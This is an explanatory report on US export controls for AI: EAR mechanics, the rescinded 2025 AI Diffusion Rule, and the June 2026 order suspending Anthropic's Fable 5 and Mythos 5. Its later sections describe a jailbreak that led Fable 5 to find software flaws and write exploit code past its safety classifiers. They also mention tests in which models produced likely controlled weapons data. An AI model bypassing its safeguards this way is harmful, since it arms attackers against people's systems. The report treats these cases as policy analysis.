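# Export controls and national-security limits on foreign access to advanced AI models

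## Export control law and how it can reach an AI model

In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend exports of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to every destination and every foreign national. The fear was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain them, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick acted under export control law, which requires government permission before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people. Governments wrote most of this law for machines, materials and technical drawings. It is harder to apply to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because it is often unclear what crosses a border when someone abroad uses one.

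The United States runs three such systems, which Cremean (2025) describes in *AI Export Controls*. The State Department licenses weapons exports. The Treasury enforces sanctions against named countries, companies and people. The Commerce Department controls dual-use items, including commercial AI, which have civilian uses but also military, terrorist or law-enforcement ones. Congress gave Commerce its current powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Congress drafted ECRA broadly with emerging technology in mind, but Cremean found that up to 2025 BIS had mostly controlled the hardware that runs AI and had left nearly all AI software uncontrolled.

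### From item to license

An exporter first has to know whether the EAR apply at all. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter that fixes their scope, they cover everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, and some foreign-made products that contain US parts or come from US technology. They do not cover most software and technology that someone has already published without restrictions on passing it on. On its face that exclusion takes in an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. (Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever holds the file can run the model.)

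Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on the facts of the transaction. BIS tells exporters to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

1. The exporter classifies the item by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number. An item with no entry gets the label EAR99 and, as BIS notes, needs no license in most situations.
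2. The exporter looks up the destination on a chart of countries. An "X" where the country meets the item's reason for control means that BIS requires a license, unless one of the standing license exceptions applies.
3. The exporter checks the end user and the end use. A forbidden recipient or purpose can trigger a license requirement even for an EAR99 item.
4. If the exporter needs a license, it applies, and BIS grants or refuses. Before refusing, BIS sends a letter giving its reason, and the applicant has 45 days to change the agency's mind.

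At the first step, the list no longer has an entry for the weights of advanced AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule that created the entry, and formally did so in November 2026. Any license requirement for a general-purpose model therefore has to come from the third step or from a special order.

Under the EAR, an *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, including by email. A *reexport* goes from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use within a foreign country. A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, green-card holders and certain protected people such as refugees are not foreign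 persons.

The reach of the deemed-export rule depends largely on the meaning of "release". BIS considers technology released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or learns it through a spoken or written exchange. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which machines execute.

### Three ways for BIS to impose a requirement

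The most open way to impose export controls is to publish a rule. In November 2026 BIS issued one on advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which names the items, destinations and uses that need a license and applies to everyone who deals in those items. Drafting a rule takes time, but a published rule can take effect immediately. This one took effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for public comment to follow.

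BIS can also list foreign parties by name. The best known of its lists is the Entity List, and anyone sending a party on it an item subject to the EAR must meet the conditions of the listing.

The third instrument is the is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a license for stated exports. According to BIS guidance to industry (2024), each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, the policy BIS will follow in judging applications, and how to apply. A letter binds only its recipient, which faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as any other violator if it goes ahead without a license. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It does not publish them, and they often precede broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations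 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's order to Anthropic took this form.

### What a state can restrict

A government that wants to keep advanced AI from a foreign rival can restrict chips, model weights, hosted access to models, and what foreign staff can learn.

Chips are the easiest fit for export control because they are physical objects that someone has to ship. They can also be rented remotely, which BIS addressed in the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the exporter knows the center will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If the center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator,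 or whoever makes the transfer, needs the license. Because the requirement applies to moving the chip and to changing its use, BIS did not have to call the remote computing itself an export.

Anyone who copies a model's weights file has the whole model, and no later order can retrieve the copy. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that an adversary with a copy could run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor.

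With hosted access, the user reaches the model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API), and the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can refuse a request, keep a log or close the account. Hosted access is therefore the easiest of the four to withdraw and, legally, the hardest to describe as an export. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that export rules deal with discrete transfers of an identifiable item, while a hosted model is a service that anyone can call at any time.

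The fourth object is know-how. Engineers at an AI company see training code, internal results and unreleased models, and many of them are foreign nationals. A restriction aimed at one object can mostly affect another. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control on weights alone would restrict the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix whatever had worried the government. It would not affect ordinary foreign customers, since they never receive the weights.

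### Three cases under the traditional reading

Suppose BIS had put an American frontier model's technology on the control list and required a license to export it to any country. Which of the following would count as an export?

Sending a model's weights file from the United States to a Chinese laboratory is an export. If the laboratory then gives the file to another Chinese company, that is an in-country transfer, and if it sends a copy to an institute in Russia, that is a reexport. Each needs separate permission. Responsibility differs if the laboratory steals the file. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a hacker who breaks into a database of technology causes the release, and that the unwitting victim is not responsible for the theft.

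On the traditional reading, a German firm that queries the model on a server in Virginia does not cause an export of the model. This view dates to a January letter in which BIS (2009) told a company that selling computing capacity over the internet is a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider also did not have to ask about customers' nationality. That letter concerned customers who ran programs on rented machines. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is closer to the case of a hosted model, because the customer used the seller's own application in the cloud without downloading it. BIS again found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back. DeButts (2014), summarizing the opinions for industry, took them to mean that software companies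 could serve customers abroad without export authorization.

The 2016 revision supports the same reading. BIS wrote that, with two narrow exceptions, the EAR do not control services as such, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because such access reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this reasoning to Anthropic's models, since the user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

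This reading is limited because each advisory opinion addresses the facts in a particular letter, and both of these concerned a server in the United States or capacity provided from one. If the American company served its German customers from Frankfurt, it would first have to send the weights there. The EAR exempt technology that stays encrypted end to end, but the exemption would probably not help because the company must decrypt the weights to run the model.

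The 2014 opinion also said briefly that there might still be an export of *technology*. If the German firm asks for the design of a controlled radar component and the model supplies it, the design has gone to Germany even though the model has stayed in Virginia. The EAR's definition of technology does not depend on whether a person or a machine produced it. The Just Security article on model outputs reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, which put straightforward questions to models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled weapons data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the results show that models can produce such material but reveal little about its quality. The article argues that the company offering the model would be the exporter, even if the user had jailbroken the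 model, meaning tricked it into doing something its safeguards are meant to refuse. This argument supports controlling certain answers, but it does not make routine queries, such as one about a tax form, exports.

**A Canadian engineer works on the model in San Francisco.** If she reads the controlled source code, or a colleague explains a controlled training method to her, that is a deemed export to Canada, and her employer needs a license beforehand. If she had a green card, she would not be a foreign person and the rule would not apply. If she had been born in Iran and later become a Canadian citizen, the export would still be to Canada, because only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. If she used the finished model through the same chat window as any customer, she would be in the same position as the German firm, and on the traditional reading nothing would be released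 to her.

It is not entirely clear whether giving a foreign person in the United States access to a model's weights is a deemed export. Rozenshtein treats weights as the technology itself, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release. Both are likely right. But weights are billions of numbers that a machine executes and no human can read. Object code fits the same description, and giving it to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export.

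So the first case is an export, the third usually is, and the second is not, though the content of particular answers may be. Lutnick's letter nevertheless treated hosted access as a release that needs a license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this position novel, and a customer of Anthropic is challenging it in court.

### Ad hoc and coordinated governance

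*Ad hoc governance* is control by case-by-case orders and requests instead of a standing rule with published criteria. An is-informed letter is a clear example. BIS addresses it to one company, keeps it confidential, and need not explain what another company would have to do to avoid one. Just Security describes the Anthropic order as one of the "one-off, private directives" that leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. War on the Rocks made a similar criticism in July 2026, that nobody had a trusted, standardized process for evaluating the government's technical claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. That criticism holds even if the claim was sound.

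*Coordinated governance* means rules that several states adopt together, with some way of checking that each state follows them. Publishing a rule resolves the first complaint but doesn't make the rule coordinated. The November 2026 chip rule has public criteria, but one government wrote it, and BIS backs it by warning that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions and tighter licensing.

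Governments have some experience of coordinating export controls. BIS worked with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom to list 50 categories of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons programs. BIS also normally claims authority over certain foreign-made chipmaking machines, however little US content they have, but it gives up that claim over a machine when the country exporting it has its own export controls on it, as Japan has had since 2023 and the Netherlands since 2024. These arrangements meet the first half of the definition. The second half, a way for each government to check on the others, is harder to meet, and would be harder still for an AI model file that fits on a few disks than for a machine the size of a bus.

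## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its license for model weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was the first US attempt to control model weights by published rule. The rule introduced a worldwide license requirement for the advanced chips that developers use to train frontier models and for the weights of the most advanced models.

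BIS singled out weights because they are the hardest part of a model for a rival to replace. Developers often document a model's architecture and code in public, and a competent team can reverse-engineer much of the rest. But without trained weights the model's output is meaningless, and training new ones takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. BIS intended its controls on chips and weights to reinforce each other, so that a country that could not obtain the weights could not train its own either.

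### The threshold of 10^26 operations

BIS added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the weights of any closed model that took 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) or more arithmetic operations to train. The total included fine-tuning and other later training but not the collection and curation of data.

A developer can estimate its total with a standard approximation: training compute is about 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and roughly four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens:

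6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

This model would barely have come under the rule. With half the data, it would have used about 5 × 10^25 operations and needed no license. Doubling the parameters to 800 billion would then have brought it back to the threshold. Some models use only part of their weights for each token. The formula counts only the weights in use, so a very large model can have a modest total.

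The threshold therefore measures how much arithmetic went into training. BIS called this a "reasonable proxy" for performance because, for a fixed architecture, more compute generally goes with better results. Compute is also useful in practice because developers budget it in advance, so a company could know before training whether its model would need a license.

But "for a fixed architecture" is a large qualification. BIS acknowledged in the same rule that some developers' private algorithmic advances let them get more ability out of the same compute. As methods improve, a threshold fixed at 10^26 lets through more capable models. The total also leaves out the compute a model uses while answering, which can improve its answers considerably. Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on a large one's outputs, to pass on part of the large model's ability at a fraction of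 the cost.

One of the dangers BIS cited was a model trained on chemical or biological data that helps non-experts design weapons. A specialized model of that kind could be trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case the rule would not have covered it. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

BIS chose not to set a lower threshold because the weights of smaller models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers also offered such models, so requiring a license for them would have achieved little.

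### The exemption for open-weight models

The entry did not cover any model whose developer had published its weights. BIS judged that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It concluded that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Among those who benefit, it mentioned small groups that study model safety, companies that build translation software, and outside researchers who want to check a model's dangers. BIS also cited a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency. NTIA had recommended active monitoring, in which the government collects evidence on open-weight models and compares it with set thresholds to decide when to change its approach.

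Two further provisions widened the exemption. A developer that trained published weights further and kept the result private needed no license as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. A closed model also needed no license if its training had used less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. If that figure had reached 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt, because nobody would have had a reason to steal it. The effective threshold could therefore rise as open models improved, and the rule covered only closed models that were ahead of the best open ones.

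Under the exemption, an American company could have posted its model weights on the internet for everyone, including the Chinese military, without a license. To send the same weights only to a bank in Brazil, it would have needed a license and would probably not have received one. BIS answered that no one had yet published a model as strong as those the rule covered and that the government would keep watching.

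### Three groups of countries

BIS grouped destinations by the risk that chips or model weights would be diverted or misused. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* lists 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones, and a middle group containing all the others.

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Controlled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | The United States and Canada; the United Kingdom and Norway; ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden); Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; Australia and New Zealand | Generally no license, if the buyer certifies that it will follow the conditions | No license, if storage meets security conditions |
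| Middle | All other countries, such as Brazil, India and Poland | Presumption of approval, up to a national cap | Presumption of denial |
| Embargoed | 25 destinations, most importantly China | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

For model weights, the rule in effect created two groups. A Polish company and a Chinese company faced the same presumption of denial, although the Polish one could buy a fair number of chips.

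A company's group depended more on where it or its ultimate parent was headquartered than on where its servers were. A French company could have kept a controlled model in a São Paulo data center without a license, while a Brazilian company's subsidiary in Paris would have needed a license to receive one. The same terms applied to American developers that placed their own models abroad, which BIS expected some to do to serve foreign customers well. Any facility holding the weights had to meet three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines for data centers by January 2026. The exception did not allow anyone to store weights in an embargoed country.

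The new license requirement left foreign staff mostly unaffected. Under the legal text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), it did not apply to deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the low-risk group. The Canadian engineer in San Francisco from the earlier example could have worked with the weights without a license, and so could a Chinese colleague on the permanent staff. BIS had therefore avoided the problem Rozenshtein describes, in which a control on weights prevents a company's own researchers from doing their work.

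BIS also placed no new restrictions on hosted access. The Brazilian bank could have used the model through an API, even though it could not have obtained the weights. BIS presented this as the way for the rest of the world to benefit from frontier models while the weights stayed in a few secure locations.

### Weights trained abroad on US chips

BIS also controlled weights produced abroad, since developers could otherwise have avoided the rule by training their models outside the United States. It did this through a foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made items under US law because American technology helped to make them. If a data center abroad used advanced chips subject to the EAR to train a model past the threshold, the weights became subject to the EAR too, wherever they were later sent. BIS reasoned that nobody can train at this scale without advanced chips, and it had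 found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology.

A French laboratory that trained such a model in France on Nvidia chips, for example, could have shared the weights with a German company, subject to the security conditions. It would have needed a US license to give them to a Brazilian customer, even if no American took part in the deal. The controls would still have applied after further training on hardware without any US technology, unless the laboratory published the weights.

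If the US subsidiary of a company from outside the low-risk group rented computing power from an American cloud provider to train a controlled model, BIS also warned the provider to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. A provider that failed to ask risked liability for aiding a violation.

### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS argued that a single diversion to a terrorist group could give that group permanent use of the model, because nobody can recall a copied file. Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries the chip controls did not cover, which suggested that controls on a short list of countries would be evaded. BIS therefore required a license for exports to every country, with exceptions where the risk seemed low. The delay from licensing would also give officials time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards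 before the weights spread. MacKenzie called the framework "an important step forward" in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

This is a good argument for caution about sending weights abroad, but a weaker account of how a rival would get them. The rule set security conditions for weights stored in other countries but required nothing of a developer that kept its weights on a poorly defended server in California.

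Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Steptoe reports that several prominent American technology firms thought the rule would hold back US business without addressing the security concern. TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports* reports that firms also warned that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

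That warning was mainly about chips, and it is less convincing for weights. Developers of the best closed models rarely give the weights to anyone, and foreign customers would have kept their hosted access. The warning does apply to a bank or ministry that insists on running a model on its own machines, because if it cannot get an American closed model, it can download an open-weight one, including a Chinese one. BIS could reply that the open model would be less capable, but only as long as open models trail closed ones.

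US partners and allies protested too, according to Morrison Foerster. Only 10 of the 27 EU member states were on the low-risk list, which divided a single market in which companies operate freely. BIS had chosen countries whose governments took measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Governments in the middle group could have their national chip caps doubled if they gave Washington security assurances, but they had no comparable way to improve their companies' chances of receiving model weights, however good their export controls were.

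### Eighteen months on the books without enforcement

Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The criticism fits the chip provisions, which set caps by country, company and quarter. The part on weights was simpler, with one list entry and one license exception.

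Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The three guidance documents BIS issued alongside the announcement all concerned chips, and nothing replaced the control on weights.

Entry 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, however, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a final rule for review, which the government's regulatory agenda had described as rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule. BIS withdrew the final rule about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

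Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can vote it down. Commerce argued that it had only begun a process and told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of May 12, found that the planned repeal was not a rule because it was still only a plan. It found that the policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule was a rule, because it was final and applied to everyone, so Commerce had to submit it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reported afterwards that BIS had not submitted the policy or indicated whether it would.

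Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that the regulation requiring a license to export the weights of the largest closed models was still legally in force in mid-2026. Lutnick's department had already decided to ignore it when he wrote to Anthropic that June.

BIS repealed the rule on November 19, 2026, as part of its new rule on rented chips, and said it had never enforced the old rule. Morrison Foerster notes that two parts survived, a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US law over foreign-made advanced chips. Entry 4E091 was removed, but China's draft controls of October 2026 use the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

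### Notice, criteria and equal treatment

Because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, no one knows whether it would have kept any model weights from the recipients it was meant to exclude. The rule did give companies things that an is-informed letter does not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies four months to comply with the rule and a year to meet its security conditions, and invited public comments in the meantime. Congress exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before issuing export rules, so the agency could have required compliance immediately. BIS justified the delay by citing the Export Control Reform Act, which directs it to make rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely".

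Companies could also apply the criteria themselves. A developer could do the multiplication above before training a model, ask BIS for a classification if the answer was unclear, and look up which customers it could supply. It could then train with less compute or store the weights in a better-protected building. A company that receives an is-informed letter has not had this chance to plan ahead.

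BIS applied the threshold to all developers, including foreign ones that trained on US chips. It did not treat all countries the same, however, and allies complained about this. The drawback of such a general rule is that, unlike a letter, a fixed threshold cannot respond to a flaw discovered in one model.

The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, but it does not cover rules "of particular applicability", which GAO defines as those that address an identified entity and the facts specific to it. A letter giving an order to one AI company probably fits that description, in which case the department would not have to send it to Congress.

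## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic learned at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that both models needed an export license. The Diffusion Rule had given developers advance notice, but this order gave Anthropic none. By about 10 pm, no customer in any country could use either model. Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

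### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards and in who may use them.

Anthropic had introduced an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It could find software flaws that human experts had missed for decades and combine several of them into a working attack. Anthropic thought it too dangerous to sell openly, so it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing to let them fix their software before attackers found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the program began with 12 American technology and financial companies. By June, about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

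On June 9 Anthropic offered these partners Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5 to everyone else. Fable 5 came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the other sessions, Fable 5 users had effectively the same model as Glasswing partners.

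Public access to such a model was therefore only as safe as the classifiers, and Anthropic warned at launch that someone would probably get past them eventually. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic planned to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch them in use, and it began keeping all customer traffic for 30 days to help detect them.

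### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the days after its release. They found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call he had scheduled about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next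 morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The NSA said it believed users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

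Anthropic did not take the models down, and Lutnick's letter arrived almost three hours after the deadline. He told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a license to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026), and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

The letter came about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, and the shutdown followed less than five hours later. The government could move this fast partly because both models were hosted. But Fable 5 had already been public for three days, and the order could not undo anything its users had learned from it.

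### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

The license requirement applied only to foreign persons, so Americans in the United States could legally keep using Fable 5. Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A billing address or internet connection shows roughly where someone is but not their nationality, and the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

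Many of Anthropic's customers are also businesses that build the model into their own software. Greenberg Traurig points out that complying meant controlling internal tools, automated agents and any other system that sends requests to the model. A bank in Chicago, for example, would have had to find out which of its employees were foreign nationals and block them in every program that used Fable 5. Anthropic, which never sees those employees, would have had to rely on the bank to do this correctly and would have faced criminal penalties if the bank failed.

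The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom needed the models for their work.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and used export controls to do it, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down completely. There is good evidence for the first half of this claim. By Anthropic's account, officials had asked it that afternoon to take the models down and had said nothing about foreign users. An official also told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, a reason that applies equally to domestic users. It is less certain that officials knew Anthropic could not separate foreign users from domestic ones, though they had spent much of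 the day talking to the company.

If Transformer is right, the order achieved its purpose. It was a very imprecise measure against foreign intelligence services. An order limited to China and Russia would have added little, since Anthropic already prohibited access from China and an intelligence officer can use a front company in a third country. But an officer can also pose as an American. Telling him apart from other customers requires identity checks, which Anthropic did not have and had no time to build because the order took effect the same evening.

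### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic announced the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair process that Congress has set out in law and that is based on technical facts.

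By Sunday, June 14, Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington. The same day, a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked the government to lift the order because companies were using the models for defense. SC Media counted more than 100 signatories; Reuters reported more than 80. On Monday the Anthropic staff met Commerce officials and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and Lutnick often spoke to the company by phone, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026).

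By Tuesday those talks had ended without agreement. According to press accounts, officials were demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. By Thursday the two sides were reportedly working on a joint method for judging how dangerous a given jailbreak is, a more achievable goal.

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this reduced friction. When Lutnick next wrote to the company, on June 26, he addressed the letter to Brown.

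In that letter, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it was the more dangerous version. That sequence is understandable because the government could check a list of named organizations, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account.

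The June 26 letter was also much more precise than the first. It allowed access by employer, so a French engineer at an approved company could use the model without a nationality check. Lutnick could perhaps have written the original order this way, at least for Mythos 5, because Anthropic already knew who its Glasswing partners were and the administration had approved a list of them a few weeks earlier.

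On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited even though the requirement had ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had restored the model to a set of US organizations and was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad.

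### What Amazon's finding showed

Anthropic's main defense was that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing new. In its first statement, it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, that other public models could also find.

Anthropic later repeated Amazon's work on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had not mentioned that demonstration in its June 12 statement, which described only identifying flaws.

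Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

Officials described a far worse problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. The NSA reportedly held a similar view.

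Anthropic's tests are good evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained. If a Chinese model gives the same answers, withholding Fable 5 does not keep those answers from China. The tests are weaker evidence about what the technique could have yielded. Weak and strong models both find easy flaws, so a test on easy flaws cannot show whether the same prompts would have led Fable 5 to find difficult ones. Anthropic says they would not have, because the technique reached only a borderline task that its classifiers blocked out of caution. Officials published no evidence to the contrary, and according to Anthropic's statement, they had given the company only verbal evidence by the time of the shutdown.

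Based on the public record, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this jailbreak, but that does not show that Fable 5 was safe to release. The UK institute's partial success, which came before the launch, was a more serious warning than Amazon's finding.

### The charge of recklessness

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, gave the fullest version of this account on June 13. He wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused because he did not consider the jailbreak serious, and that the administration had then reluctantly issued the order.

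A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said that in its first call the government demanded a takedown but gave no details. Officials said they had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was hard to reach.

The two sides agree that officials wanted the models down and that Anthropic left them up while arguing that the finding was minor. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that Bessent told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision. An official who believed the NSA would have taken an argument about whether the jailbreak was narrow as a refusal, while Anthropic did not see a demand to recall a product within 90 minutes, for unstated reasons, as a request to fix something.

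In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi thought that the supposed jailbreak was not a jailbreak and that the order was stupid, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when asked. A short voluntary pause would have cost the company some revenue. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it might have prevented the order.

Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honor the executive order of June 2, which set up voluntary government review of powerful models before release. They had told the company that Fable 5 would be the first test case. Anthropic's side replied that it had worked with the government on testing before the launch. One source close to the company said officials had been notified several times and had not objected, while others said officials had explicitly approved the release. The voluntary process had existed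 for only one week and had no agreed way of recording whether officials had approved a release or just not objected.

### Mythos 5 and the fear of Chinese access

The jailbreak cannot explain the whole order. It bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, whose users already had the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Restricting Mythos 5 makes sense only if the government was worried about who those users were.

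Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organizations that would receive Mythos, many of them abroad, and the officials had approved the list. The company later told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on *The Washington Post*, report that one of the added organizations was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other press accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties.

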